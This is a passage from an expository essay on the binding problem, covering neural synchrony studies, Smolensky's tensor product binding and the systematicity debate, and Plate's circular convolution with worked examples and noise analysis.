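He proposes instead that the neurons for all the features of an attended object fire more strongly. In the curve-tracing task, activity did increase for the attended curve, first at its start and then further along. An experiment in mice suggests that this later activity is necessary. When researchers silenced the visual cortex just after its initial response, mice could still detect a pattern on a plain grey background but could not separate a figure from a textured one.

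On this account, the brain flexibly groups one object at a time. A single "more active" label can separate a red square from a blue circle, but with three objects, the pairings of the two unattended ones remain ambiguous until attention moves. This fits Treisman's theory, and Roelfsema reports that people asked to trace several curves do so one after another. The account also means some other mechanism must preserve each pairing after attention moves on.

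Two studies from 2026 defend the idea that neurons bind features by synchronizing their firing. *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (Karimian, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) argues that synchrony is useful because it weakens with distance and with differences in contrast, and nearby, similar patches usually belong together. Eight people had to find a rectangle in a texture, and they did worse when its elements were further apart or more varied in contrast, as a model of synchronizing neurons predicted. But the study did not record brain activity, and differences in the model's firing rates also predicted performance, though less strongly.

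In *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, Pagnotta, Santo-Angles and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 26 people who had to remember the locations of three coloured circles for two seconds. When people later gave the location of the wrong circle, their alpha rhythm (8 to 14 cycles per second) had kept less consistent timing than on accurate trials. Imprecise trials did not differ significantly from accurate ones, which Pagnotta and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is specific to mispairing. The evidence for this is weak, because imprecise trials did not differ significantly from mispaired ones either. The measure also can't show whether the neurons for a colour fired in step with the neurons for its location.

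The case against gamma synchrony as a general binding code in vision looks stronger than the case for it. Whether timing helps hold pairings in memory is less settled.

### What a binding operator should do

Binding operators are an attempt to get the flexibility of timing in an ordinary vector, without a rhythm or a separate slot for each object. Ideally, an operator would meet five requirements:

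- **Distinct codes:** different pairings get different vectors, and these stay different when added together.
- **Recovery:** unbinding works, at least approximately.
- **Immediate use:** the operator works on a pair it has never encountered, with no further training. Coarse conjunctive units do this only partly.
- **Fixed size:** a bound pair has as many entries as each of its members, and a scene as many as a single object. Slots fail here, since each new object needs more units.
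- **Nesting:** a bound structure can itself be a filler, as "John loves Mary" is in "Peter knows that John loves Mary". This is hard with timing, because a single rhythm marks only one level of grouping.

Holyoak and Hummel would also require an item to keep the same representation whatever it is bound to, and they argue that operators based on multiplication violate this. Some operators also fail requirements already on the list. For example, the tensor product, which amounts to a grid of conjunctive units computed directly from two vectors, allows exact recovery but does not keep the representation at a fixed size.

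## The tensor product

The tensor product can represent red squares without requiring a designer to set aside a unit for them or a network to learn one. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky presented the method in 1987 in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. His longer *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proves its main properties.

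The method turns a structure into one array of numbers:

1. Split the structure into roles and fillers, and give each role and each filler a vector.
2. For each filler and its role, multiply every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. A filler with $n$ entries and a role with $m$ entries give a grid of $nm$ products, written $f \otimes r$.
3. Add the grids, entry by entry:

$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k$$

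The last step is still a sum, but its terms are now pairs instead of separate attributes, so regrouping them doesn't change which attributes belong together.

### A worked example

Take two colours and two shapes, each with a vector of two entries:

$$\text{red} = \text{square} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad \text{blue} = \text{circle} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

The vectors for red and square have the same values, but red's are on the colour units and square's are on the shape units. Each colour activates both colour units, so the code is fully distributed. Adding the vectors gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$ on both the colour units and the shape units, whichever picture we started with.

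For the tensor product, let the rows of the grid correspond to the colour units and the columns to the shape units. The red square and blue circle give

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the red circle and blue square give

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

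We can find which shape is red by multiplying each row by the matching entry of the red vector and adding the rows. The first matrix gives $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$, which is square. The second gives $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$, which is circle. Doing the same with the blue vector gives circle for the first matrix and square for the second.

This doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers. For the tensor product, the difference $\Delta$ between the two pictures' totals factorizes:

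$$\Delta = (\text{red} - \text{blue}) \otimes (\text{square} - \text{circle})$$

If the two colours have different vectors, and the two shapes do too, then both brackets are nonzero, so the grid has at least one nonzero entry.

The false candidates that a plain sum allows also disappear. The inner product of two bound pairs is the product of the inner products of their members:

$$\langle a\otimes b,\; a'\otimes b'\rangle = \langle a,a'\rangle\,\langle b,b'\rangle$$

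Testing the first picture for a red square therefore gives 1. Testing it for a red circle gives 0, because the red object has the wrong shape and the circle has the wrong colour. With a plain sum, the two tests gave about the same score.

### Choosing the roles

In this example each colour is a role and each shape is its filler, though we could swap the labels without changing anything. For a sentence, the roles are usually grammatical, so "John loves Mary" becomes John ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ action + Mary ⊗ object.

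A bad choice of roles can bring the binding problem back. Smolensky gives the example of storing two letter pairs, *ab* and *cd*, in the same grid. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", then *a* and *c* both fill the first role and *b* and *d* both fill the second, so the total is the same as for *ad* and *cb*. If each role instead specifies the letter that follows, *a* is bound to "before *b*" and *c* to "before *d*". The total then differs from that for *ad* and *cb*, which bind *a* to "before *d*" and *c* to "before *b*".

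Roles based on neighbours can fail to distinguish some strings. If each role specifies the letters on both sides, and each binding counts only once, *aaa* and *aaaa* have the same bindings. Multiplication preserves the pairs, but the designer still has to choose pairs that identify the structure.

### Local codes and slots as special cases

Suppose a word has four letter positions, with role vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and so on. Multiplying a letter's vector by (0,1,0,0) copies it into the second column of the grid and leaves the other columns at zero, so each column is a slot for one position. If the letter's vector also has a single 1, so does the product, and we are back to one unit per combination of letter and position.

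NETtalk, with its seven pools of letter units, fits this last pattern. An early unpublished version described each letter by features such as closed loops, so its pools were ordinary slots. Other models of the 1980s, such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for English past tenses, used distributed vectors for both roles and fillers. That network represented each speech sound together with its two neighbours, and Smolensky analyses it as a three-way tensor product with many of the units removed.

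In a network whose units only compute weighted sums, these codes support the same computations, because a change of coordinates converts one into another. They still differ in how damage to units affects them and in what a network can learn with the usual learning rules. The equivalence fails when the units are nonlinear.

Distributed roles have two advantages over slots. Similar roles can have similar vectors, so what a network learns about one position can carry over to a neighbouring one. Distributed roles also don't limit a structure to a fixed number of positions.

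### Exact and noisy unbinding

The colour vectors in the worked example are orthogonal, which makes unbinding easy. To see what happens otherwise, take two roles of length 1 that overlap considerably:

$$r_1 = (1, 0), \qquad r_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

If two roles $r_1$ and $r_2$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the tensor $T = f_1 \otimes r_1 + f_2 \otimes r_2$ stores their fillers with interference. Multiplying $T$ by $r_1$ and summing over the role entries gives $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$, which is the right filler mixed with a good deal of the wrong one. In general, when all roles have length 1, each wrong filler appears in the result with a weight equal to the cosine between its role and the role used as the key.

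We can remove the intrusion by using a different key. The vector $u_1 = (1, -0.75)$ has an inner product of 1 with $r_1$ and 0 with $r_2$, so multiplying $T$ by $u_1$ returns exactly $f_1$. Likewise, $u_2 = (0, 1.25)$ returns exactly $f_2$. These keys are called dual vectors. They exist whenever the roles in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proves that unbinding is then exact for any number of stored pairs, provided each role has only one filler. (If a role has two fillers, unbinding returns their sum, so a scene with a red square and a red circle returns square + circle for red.)

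Exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, so role vectors with $m$ entries allow at most $m$ roles. Each dual vector depends on all the roles in use, so it may change when a new role is added. Very similar roles make the dual vectors long. For two roles of length 1 with cosine $c$, each dual vector has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 1.25 in the example but about 7 when $c$ = 0.99. Unbinding can amplify noise in the stored grid by up to the same factor.

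Using the role itself as the key avoids these calculations, and the errors stay small if the roles are nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonal roles can also outnumber the dimensions. A tensor product can always take another pair, though each one adds slightly more noise to all of them, whereas a network with seven slots holds seven items perfectly and has no room for an eighth. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. A large enough structure exceeds what the grid can represent faithfully, but the grid still reflects every filler.

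He estimates the noise for random role vectors of length 1 with $N$ entries. The average size of the cosine between two of them is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

which is 0.025 for $N$ = 1,000. At that rate, the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 41 pairs. But this assumes that no errors cancel, and Smolensky himself calls the estimate very conservative. If the fillers are also random and unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and with 41 pairs the total error is only about $\sqrt{40/1000} = 0.2$ times the size of the correct filler.

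All of this is easy to build into a network. Each unit in the grid multiplies the activity of one filler unit by the activity of one role unit, and running the same connections in the other direction performs unbinding. The grid is mathematically the same as the connection weights in a simple associative memory that strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active. (Linear attention, a variant of the attention mechanism in language models, also stores a sum of outer products, another name for these grids.)

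One set of filler and role units can create only one binding at a time, but the grid can hold many. Smolensky suggests that human vision works similarly, since we maintain a huge number of bindings across a scene but establish them for only a small region at a time, in steps of roughly 50 milliseconds.

### How the size grows

If every vector has 1,000 entries, binding a pair takes $10^6$ numbers and binding a triple takes $10^9$. For a large vocabulary, this is still fewer than dedicating a unit to each combination. Ten thousand colours and ten thousand shapes would need $10^8$ dedicated units, while a grid of $10^6$ numbers can represent any of the combinations with a little crosstalk.

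Nested structures need far more numbers. In "Peter knows that John loves Mary", the clause "John loves Mary" already takes a million numbers, and binding it to the role "thing known" multiplies that by a thousand. With vectors of $n$ entries, a structure nested $d$ levels deep needs $n^{d+1}$ numbers, counting a simple role–filler pair as one level. The grid for Peter as the knower also has a different shape from the grid for what Peter knows, so we can't add them without extra units or padding.

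Another approach gives every position in a sentence's tree, such as "left branch of the right branch", its own role vector and uses only single words as fillers. This avoids repeated multiplication, but each level of a binary tree has twice as many positions as the one above. A tree ten levels deep has 1,024 positions at the bottom, and if all of them are in use, exact unbinding needs role vectors with at least 1,024 entries.

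In return, we can operate on the whole tree at once, without taking it apart word by word. Smolensky shows that a single matrix multiplication can extract a tree's left or right half, and that another linear operation joins two trees into a larger one.

Even so, Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* calls implementations of the tensor product "thoroughly impractical" because of this exponential growth, and reports that later research made little use of them. Later operators, starting with circular convolution, compress the grid back to $n$ numbers, which introduces some noise.

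### The dispute over systematic thought

Smolensky was arguing against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who claimed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thinking works like a language, since both thoughts then have the same parts and follow the same grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems that work this way classical.

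Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes their conclusion as a dilemma for neural networks. Either a network merely implements a classical system, much as machine code implements a higher-level programming language, or it is inadequate as a model of thought. Smolensky writes that he began his work on tensor products in response to this attack.

He responds that a tensor product network gets systematicity from its binding operation. If the network has vectors for John, Mary and loves, and vectors for the roles, the same multiplications and additions produce both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", with no additional units or training for the second.

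Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a thought are not really present in the tensor. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes "Jack", but the tensor for the same thought need not contain Jack's vector. In the worked example, the numbers for the first picture are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the vector for red does not appear among them. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent parts cannot cause anything and so cannot explain how the system behaves.

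Guarini accepts that the parts are absent and uses this to escape the dilemma. Classical systems manipulate parts that are present in the whole. A tensor product network does not, so it isn't an implementation of a classical system, yet a query can still recover who loves whom from it.

The argument about causes seems to depend on what it means for a part to be present. If we replace square with circle when building the tensor, unbinding with red returns circle instead of square. So the choice of part affects what the network does later, even though no separate pattern for the part exists in the meantime. Hadley also points out that if the argument defeats Smolensky's system, it's doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better.

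A related complaint is that a tensor has no unique set of parts. The matrix for the red square and blue circle is also equal to

$$(1,0)\otimes(1,0) + (0,1)\otimes(0,1)$$

If green and triangle were both (1,0), and yellow and star were both (0,1), the same matrix would represent a green triangle and a yellow star. Guarini responds that the network's wiring determines how it splits a vector. A classical system also needs something that makes it divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

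This reply works only for some vocabularies. If the only colours are red and blue and the only shapes are square and circle, the decomposition is unique because the vectors are linearly independent. With four colours and four shapes, all represented by two-dimensional vectors, the two scenes have the same matrix, so no network that reads the matrix can tell them apart.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing about neural networks guarantees systematicity. They argued that Smolensky can wire a network that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but that he could equally wire one that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that the objection holds for networks in general, but not for networks that use tensor products, because these can combine any filler with any role.

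I think the comparison with classical systems is the important one here.

A programmer could write a classical grammar in which "John" may only be a subject, and that system would not be systematic either. Smolensky (2019) makes this point in lecture slides, saying that classical systems stipulate systematicity rather than explain it. Both sides get systematicity from their choice of design, and neither explains why human minds have such a design.

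The exchange went on for years. Smolensky's answer to Fodor and McLaughlin ran to 67 pages, and McLaughlin (1997) had room for only a partial reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still rejected the solution, which he described as vectors that encode classical trees. More recently, McCoy (2025) fitted tensor products to the vectors of trained networks to test the hypothesis that networks develop tensor product structure without being designed to.

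### Whether a filler should look the same in every role

Holyoak and Hummel's objection about John the lover and John the beloved also applies to tensor products, and here we can work out exactly how much the two codes overlap. When all vectors have length 1, the inner product rule above gives

$$\cos(a\otimes b,\; a'\otimes b') = \cos(a,a')\,\cos(b,b')$$

If John runs in one sentence and eats in another, and the vectors for running and eating are orthogonal, the cosine between the two grids is 1 × 0 = 0. The grids are then no more similar than if the sentences were about two unrelated people. Negating both the role and filler vectors leaves the grid unchanged, because $(-a)\otimes(-b) = a \otimes b$.

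Tensor products make the similarity of two phrases equal to the product of the similarities of their parts. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, tested whether people's judgements follow this rule. A fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin are both fuzzy, but cactuses and penguins have little in common, so the tensors for the two phrases have a similarity close to zero. In two experiments, people judged things that shared a role to be similar even when they judged those things dissimilar in isolation. Martin and Doumas conclude that the brain cannot be using tensor products to bind meanings.

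A system that adds role and filler vectors and uses timing to mark which ones are paired does better on this test. With orthogonal vectors of length 1, fuzzy + cactus and fuzzy + penguin have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Holyoak and Hummel reject the argument that the grid only has to record the pairing while the original vectors for fuzzy, cactus and penguin carry the similarities. They point out that the grid has similarities of its own, including the misleading ones between opposites. They also note that in some tensor models, even the original vectors differ from role to role. These models represent "John loves Mary" as loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary, with one set of units for the agent and another for the object, so they represent John with different units in "Mary loves John".

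Smolensky's version avoids the problem with separate sets of units because all fillers share one set, and unbinding returns the same vector for John whether he is the lover or the beloved. The role vectors can also overlap. Suppose the three words in "John loves Mary" have orthogonal vectors of length 1, as do the three roles. The sentence then has a cosine of 1/3 with "Mary loves John", due entirely to the shared verb. If the agent and object roles instead have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between the sentences rises to 2/3. Unbinding with dual vectors can still recover the filler of each role exactly.

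A brain or a network could also keep the plain vectors for fuzzy and cactus on their own units alongside the grid. The two fuzzy things would then have a cosine of 1/3 instead of 0. This combined code resembles the one with an interaction term that Johnston and colleagues fitted to monkey neurons. So the experiments by Martin and Doumas count against the tensor product as a complete account of how people represent "fuzzy cactus", but not against multiplication as part of that account.

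Calmus, Wilson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structured sequence processing and combinatorial binding* that conjunctive codes and timing are complementary. Timing can control when a network binds items, and conjunctive codes can store the results for longer.

Part of the disagreement is about how strict the definition should be. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* adopts a definition that requires a system to use the same representation of Jo in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and mentions a looser one that almost all modern networks satisfy. Smolensky's tensor product uses the same vector for Jo before binding and recovers it after unbinding, but the bound code changes with Jo's role. A system that can unbind first can therefore recognize Jo in both sentences, but one that compares the bound codes directly may not.

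## Circular convolution

Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries with the tensor product produces a million numbers. Plate proposed using circular convolution instead, which adds those million products in groups to give 1,000 sums, so a bound pair is the same length as each of its members. He calls vectors built this way holographic reduced representations, because the mathematics is similar to that of holograms. "Reduced" refers to Hinton's idea of compressing a whole into a vector the size of one of its parts, so that it can become part of something larger.

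Memory researchers had already tried ordinary convolution, which also adds up products of entries but produces a longer vector. Convolving two vectors of $n$ entries gives one of $2n-1$, and convolving that with a third gives $3n-2$. When Plate first published his method in 1991, some modellers were cutting off the extra entries and others were assuming infinitely long vectors. Circular convolution keeps the length at $n$ by wrapping the extra entries around and adding them to the rest.

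### Folding the grid

To bind a key $c$ to an item $x$, compute

$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, x_{j-k}$$

for each $j$ from 0 to $n-1$. The indices wrap around modulo $n$, so $x_{-1}$ means the last entry, $x_{n-1}$. We can write the result as $t = c \circledast x$.

With three entries, the tensor product is the grid

$$\begin{pmatrix} c_0x_0 & c_0x_1 & c_0x_2\\ c_1x_0 & c_1x_1 & c_1x_2\\ c_2x_0 & c_2x_1 & c_2x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

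and the convolution is

$$t_0 = c_0x_0 + c_1x_2 + c_2x_1$$
$$t_1 = c_0x_1 + c_1x_0 + c_2x_2$$
$$t_2 = c_0x_2 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_0$$

Each entry of $t$ is the sum along one diagonal, running from top right to bottom left. The diagonal for $t_2$ crosses the grid in one piece, while the other two run off an edge and continue on the opposite side.

Circular convolution gives the two pictures different totals, although adding their short vectors gave both the sum (3, 4, 5). Red is (2, 0, 1) and square is (1, 1, 0), so red ⊛ square is (3, 2, 1). Blue ⊛ circle is (7, 3, 2), so the total for the first picture is (10, 5, 3). For the other picture, red ⊛ circle is (2, 5, 2) and blue ⊛ square is (3, 1, 4), so the total is (5, 6, 6).

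Unlike the tensor product, convolution can fail to separate the pictures for some choices of vectors. The difference between the two totals is (red − blue) ⊛ (square − circle), and two nonzero vectors can convolve to zero, as (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) do. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products*, encountered this problem when they took their vectors from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. Many pairs of rows convolved to zero. This practically never happens with random vectors.

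### Getting the item back

To unbind, we correlate $t$ with the key:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} c_j\, t_{i+j}$$

It isn't obvious that this should return anything like $x$. Expanding the first entry for $n = 3$ shows why it does:

$$y_0 = c_0t_0 + c_1t_1 + c_2t_2$$
$$= x_0\,(c_0^2 + c_1^2 + c_2^2) + (x_1 + x_2)(c_0c_1 + c_0c_2 + c_1c_2)$$

The first term is the signal, $x_0$ times the squared length of the key. The second term is noise, made up of the other entries of $x$ multiplied by products of two different entries of $c$. These products tend to cancel if the entries of $c$ are as likely to be negative as positive.

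Plate's condition for this to work is that the entries of each vector are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. Normally distributed entries qualify, and so do coin flips between $+1/\sqrt n$ and $-1/\sqrt n$. The squared length of the key is then 1 on average, and every noise term averages 0. For any $n$, the result has the form

$$y_i = (1+\xi)\,x_i + \eta_i$$

where $\xi$ has variance $2/n$ and $\eta_i$ has variance $(n-1)/n^2$.

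The variance of $\eta_i$ is almost exactly $1/n$, the same as the variance of $x_i$. So even with only one pair stored, the noise in each entry is as large as the signal, and adding dimensions doesn't change that ratio. The retrieved vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. With $k$ pairs in the sum, the other pairs add more noise, and the cosine falls to about $1/\sqrt{k+1}$.

Such a poor copy is still useful because its noise is unrelated to any particular stored vector. Its inner product with the right item averages 1, with a variance of about $(k+5)/n$, while its inner product with an unrelated item averages 0, with a variance of about $(k+1)/n$. For $k=2$ pairs and $n=512$ entries, the standard deviations are about 0.12 and 0.08, so the two scores rarely overlap. Adding dimensions reduces the overlap further.

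A key that violates the condition can destroy most of the information about $x$. For example, if every entry of $c$ is $1/\sqrt n$, then every entry of $t$ is the sum of $x$'s entries divided by $\sqrt n$, so $t$ preserves only that sum. Critics of earlier convolution memories objected that vectors from the senses rarely meet such a condition. Plate accepts this and suggests using a separate matrix memory to translate sensory vectors into suitable ones. He also points out that individual entries needn't stand for features, since each feature can have its own random vector. Many current systems avoid the problem by assigning random vectors from the start, as in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026).

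### Clean-up

Since the retrieved vector is mostly noise, recovering the exact item requires an item memory, a stored list of every vector the system might have to return. The clean-up step compares the noisy vector with each one and returns the closest match. Suppose the list has a random vector for each letter of the alphabet, and $t$ is $a \circledast b + c \circledast d + e \circledast f$. Unbinding with $a$ gives a vector close enough to $b$ for clean-up to find it. Unbinding with $g$, which isn't in any pair, gives a vector that resembles no letter, which the system can detect because even the best match has a low score.

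A vector no longer than one item can hold several pairs because it only has to store enough information to recognise the items. Reconstructing them would take far more, and the item memory supplies the rest. Picking one of 1,024 known items takes 10 bits, so three pairs, which contain six items, take at most 60 bits. Plate reports that a vector of 512 numbers easily holds three pairs.

### The Fourier view

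The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector of $n$ entries as $n$ frequency components, which are waves that add up to the original vector. Each component is a complex number with a magnitude, for the strength of the wave, and an angle, for its starting point. Circular convolution is very simple in this form:

$$c \circledast x = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(c) \odot \mathcal F(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the transform, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ reverses it, and $\odot$ multiplies matching components. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their magnitudes and adds their angles.

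We can check the rule by hand for the lowest frequency, whose component is the sum of the vector's entries. The entries of red add up to 3 and those of square add up to 2. The entries of the two vectors' convolution, (3, 2, 1), add up to 6, the product of 3 and 2.

In the Fourier view, circular convolution takes the grid of products of the two vectors' frequency components, keeps the $n$ products on the main diagonal, where the frequencies match, and discards the other $n^2-n$ in the folding. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) gives an equivalent description that puts each vector's frequency components on the diagonal of a matrix, so that binding becomes matrix multiplication.

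Computing a circular convolution directly takes $n^2$ multiplications, or a million for vectors with 1,000 entries. Using the fast Fourier transform takes a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$, and $n\log_2 n$ is about 10,000 for the same vectors. Plate found the two methods about equally fast at $n = 32$ and the Fourier method faster for longer vectors.

This leaves clean-up as the slow step, because comparing a vector of $n$ entries with $n$ stored vectors takes $n^2$ multiplications. Liu and colleagues reduced this to about $n \log n$ by giving the stored vectors a regular structure, based on rotations, so that all the comparisons can be computed together. Their vectors could store as many pairs as random ones, to within a factor of two. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which rounds each entry to $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. It made more mistakes because it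 can return any of $2^n$ patterns, not just the $n$ stored vectors.

### Approximate, exact and unitary inverses

Correlating with $c$ is the same as convolving with a rearranged copy of it:

$$c^* = (c_0, c_{n-1}, c_{n-2}, \dots, c_1)$$

If a Fourier component of $c$ has magnitude $r$ and angle $\theta$, the matching component of $c^*$ has the same magnitude and angle $-\theta$. Convolving with $c$ and then with $c^*$ therefore undoes the change of angle but multiplies the magnitude by $r^2$. According to *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), a paper on messages between AI agents, the size of the noise left by unbinding depends on how far these values of $r^2$ are from 1.

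An exact inverse would have angle $-\theta$ and magnitude $1/r$, so that $r$ cancels. It exists if no component of the key is zero, and it recovers $x$ perfectly from a single, noiseless pair. But Plate advises against it for ordinary random vectors because it amplifies whatever else is in the sum.

To see why, take a frequency at which the key has magnitude 0.1. Let $X$ be the item's component there and $N$ the crosstalk from the other pairs. Binding multiplies the item's component by 0.1, so (ignoring angles) the sum contains $0.1X + N$. The exact inverse multiplies this by 10 and returns $X + 10N$. The approximate inverse multiplies it by 0.1 and returns $0.01X + 0.1N$, which makes the item's component far too small but adds little noise to the total. The approximate inverse therefore recovers the item mainly from the frequencies at which the key is strong.

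In a key with 1,000 normally distributed entries, about 1 percent of the Fourier components have a magnitude below 0.1, so the exact inverse amplifies noise more than tenfold at about ten frequencies.

A vector whose Fourier components all have magnitude 1 avoids the dilemma, because $r$ and $1/r$ are then equal and the approximate inverse is exact. Plate calls such vectors unitary. Unbinding a single pair with a unitary key returns $x$ without noise, and unbinding from a sum leaves the crosstalk at its original strength.

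To make a unitary vector, one can draw a random vector, divide each Fourier component by its magnitude, and transform back. Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* after struggling to store more than ten pairs with ordinary random vectors. They report that this change let them store up to 100 times as many. With 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions, the average score stayed near 1 for pairs present and near 0 for pairs absent.

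I would not expect a gain that large in every system. Ganesan and colleagues define their test using the exact inverse, so much of the improvement probably comes from avoiding that inverse's instability. Compared with the approximate inverse, unitary vectors reduce the variance of an unrelated item's score only from about $(k+1)/n$ to $k/n$, which is substantial for one or two pairs but negligible for forty. Individual scores also vary widely around the stable averages, which matters for a system that has to identify a single item.

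Another limitation of unitary vectors is that their sum is generally not unitary. If a system adds several pairs and then uses the result as a key, unbinding is noisy again. Plate considered keeping every vector unitary, but that would require replacing addition with a nonlinear operation, and he left open whether this was worth it.

They are more clearly useful when a system binds repeatedly. Each convolution multiplies the magnitudes, so five rounds with the same key multiply a frequency component by 32 where the key's magnitude is 2, and divide it by 32 where the key's magnitude is 0.5. A few frequencies then dominate the result. *Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated binding to describe molecules. The method binds the properties of each atom by circular convolution, then repeatedly combines each atom's vector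 with those of its neighbours. Neural networks using these descriptions predicted more accurately than four standard methods on 10 of 17 combinations of dataset and chemical property. But predicting a property mainly requires similar molecules to have similar vectors, so we can infer little from this result about how well unbinding works.

### Six sentences in 512 dimensions

Plate tested unbinding on six short sentences, using vectors of 512 entries. Each person's vector was a sum like the earlier being + person + id<sub>Mark</sub>, divided by $\sqrt3$ to keep the length near 1. Each verb had its own agent and object roles. "Mark ate the fish" was

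$$s_1 = \frac{\text{eat} + \text{agent}_{\text{eat}} \circledast \text{Mark} + \text{object}_{\text{eat}} \circledast \text{the fish}}{\sqrt3}$$

To find out who ate, he convolved $s_1$ with the approximate inverse of the agent role and compared the result with every feature, individual, role and sentence in the item memory. The table gives the three closest matches for this and other queries, with their inner products.

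| Query | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of "Mark ate the fish" | Mark 0.62 | John 0.47 | Paul 0.41 |
| The same, using a general agent role | Mark 0.40 | John 0.34 | person 0.30 |
| Object of "Mark ate the fish" | the fish 0.69 | fish 0.44 | food 0.39 |
| Object of "John ate" | food 0.07 | the bread 0.06 | an object role 0.06 |
| Role of John in "John saw the fish" | agent of seeing 0.60 | agent 0.44 | agent of causing 0.32 |
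| Role of John in "John saw Mark" | agent of seeing 0.66 | agent 0.50 | object of seeing 0.45 |

The closest match was correct whenever the sentence contained an answer. "John ate" has no object, and the best score was close to zero, as it should be. (Plate attributes the appearance of "food" there to coincidence.)

John's score of 0.47 in the first row is close to Mark's, and most of it comes from shared components rather than noise. Dividing the sentence by $\sqrt3$ lowers Mark's expected score to about 0.58. John shares two of Mark's three components, being and person, so his expected score is two-thirds of that, or 0.38. The third component, which is specific to Mark, gives him an expected margin of 0.19. Plate calculates that a random choice of vectors gives the right answer at least 99.6 percent of the time with three other people in the item memory, and at least 98.4 percent of the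 time with 100. These probabilities are over the choice of vectors, so once the vectors are fixed, a given query either always works or always fails.

The same overlap explains the last two rows. In "John saw Mark", Mark fills the object role and resembles John, so unbinding with John also retrieves the object role. In "John saw the fish", the fish doesn't resemble John, so the object role isn't among the top three.

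Comparing whole sentences without unbinding them gives equally sensible results. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" have an inner product of 0.33, although they share every constituent. This is almost exactly what the verb alone should contribute, since it is one of three roughly equal terms. It also matches the cosine of 1/3 that tensor products give for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". "John saw Mark" and "John saw the fish" score 0.71 because they share both the verb and the agent. "The fish saw John" is about twice as similar to "John saw Mark" (0.65) as it is to "John saw the fish", because John and Mark are both people in the object role.

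This demonstration used one set of random vectors and a tiny vocabulary. The method worked at this modest size, and the scores were fairly close to the theoretical predictions. The demonstration did not test the method with thousands of similar items.

### What the compression costs and gains

Circular convolution loses the tensor product's exact unbinding, and its approximate unbinding is much noisier. With 1,000-entry vectors and 41 stored pairs, the error is about 0.2 times the size of the filler for the tensor product and about $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$ times for convolution. The system can therefore recover only items that are already on a stored list, and searching that list takes extra computation. Convolution also ignores order, because $c \circledast x = x \circledast c$, so the bound pair doesn't show which vector was the role.

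The comparison is less one-sided when both methods store the same number of values. A grid for vectors of 1,000 entries contains a million numbers, as does a convolution of vectors with a million entries. With 41 pairs, an unrelated filler's score has a standard deviation of about 0.006 for convolution, compared with 0.03 for the grid. So folding the grid doesn't waste space if the task is to recognise which filler was stored. However, every vector in the item memory must also have a million entries.

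Circular convolution belongs to a family of operators in which each entry of the result is a weighted sum of products, with one factor from each vector. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) studied this family in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*. For a small number of pairs, weights based on octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, allowed more accurate unbinding than previously known methods. For a large number of pairs, random weights worked as well as the octonion weights and the earlier methods, possibly because crosstalk from the other pairs is then the main source of error, whatever the operator.

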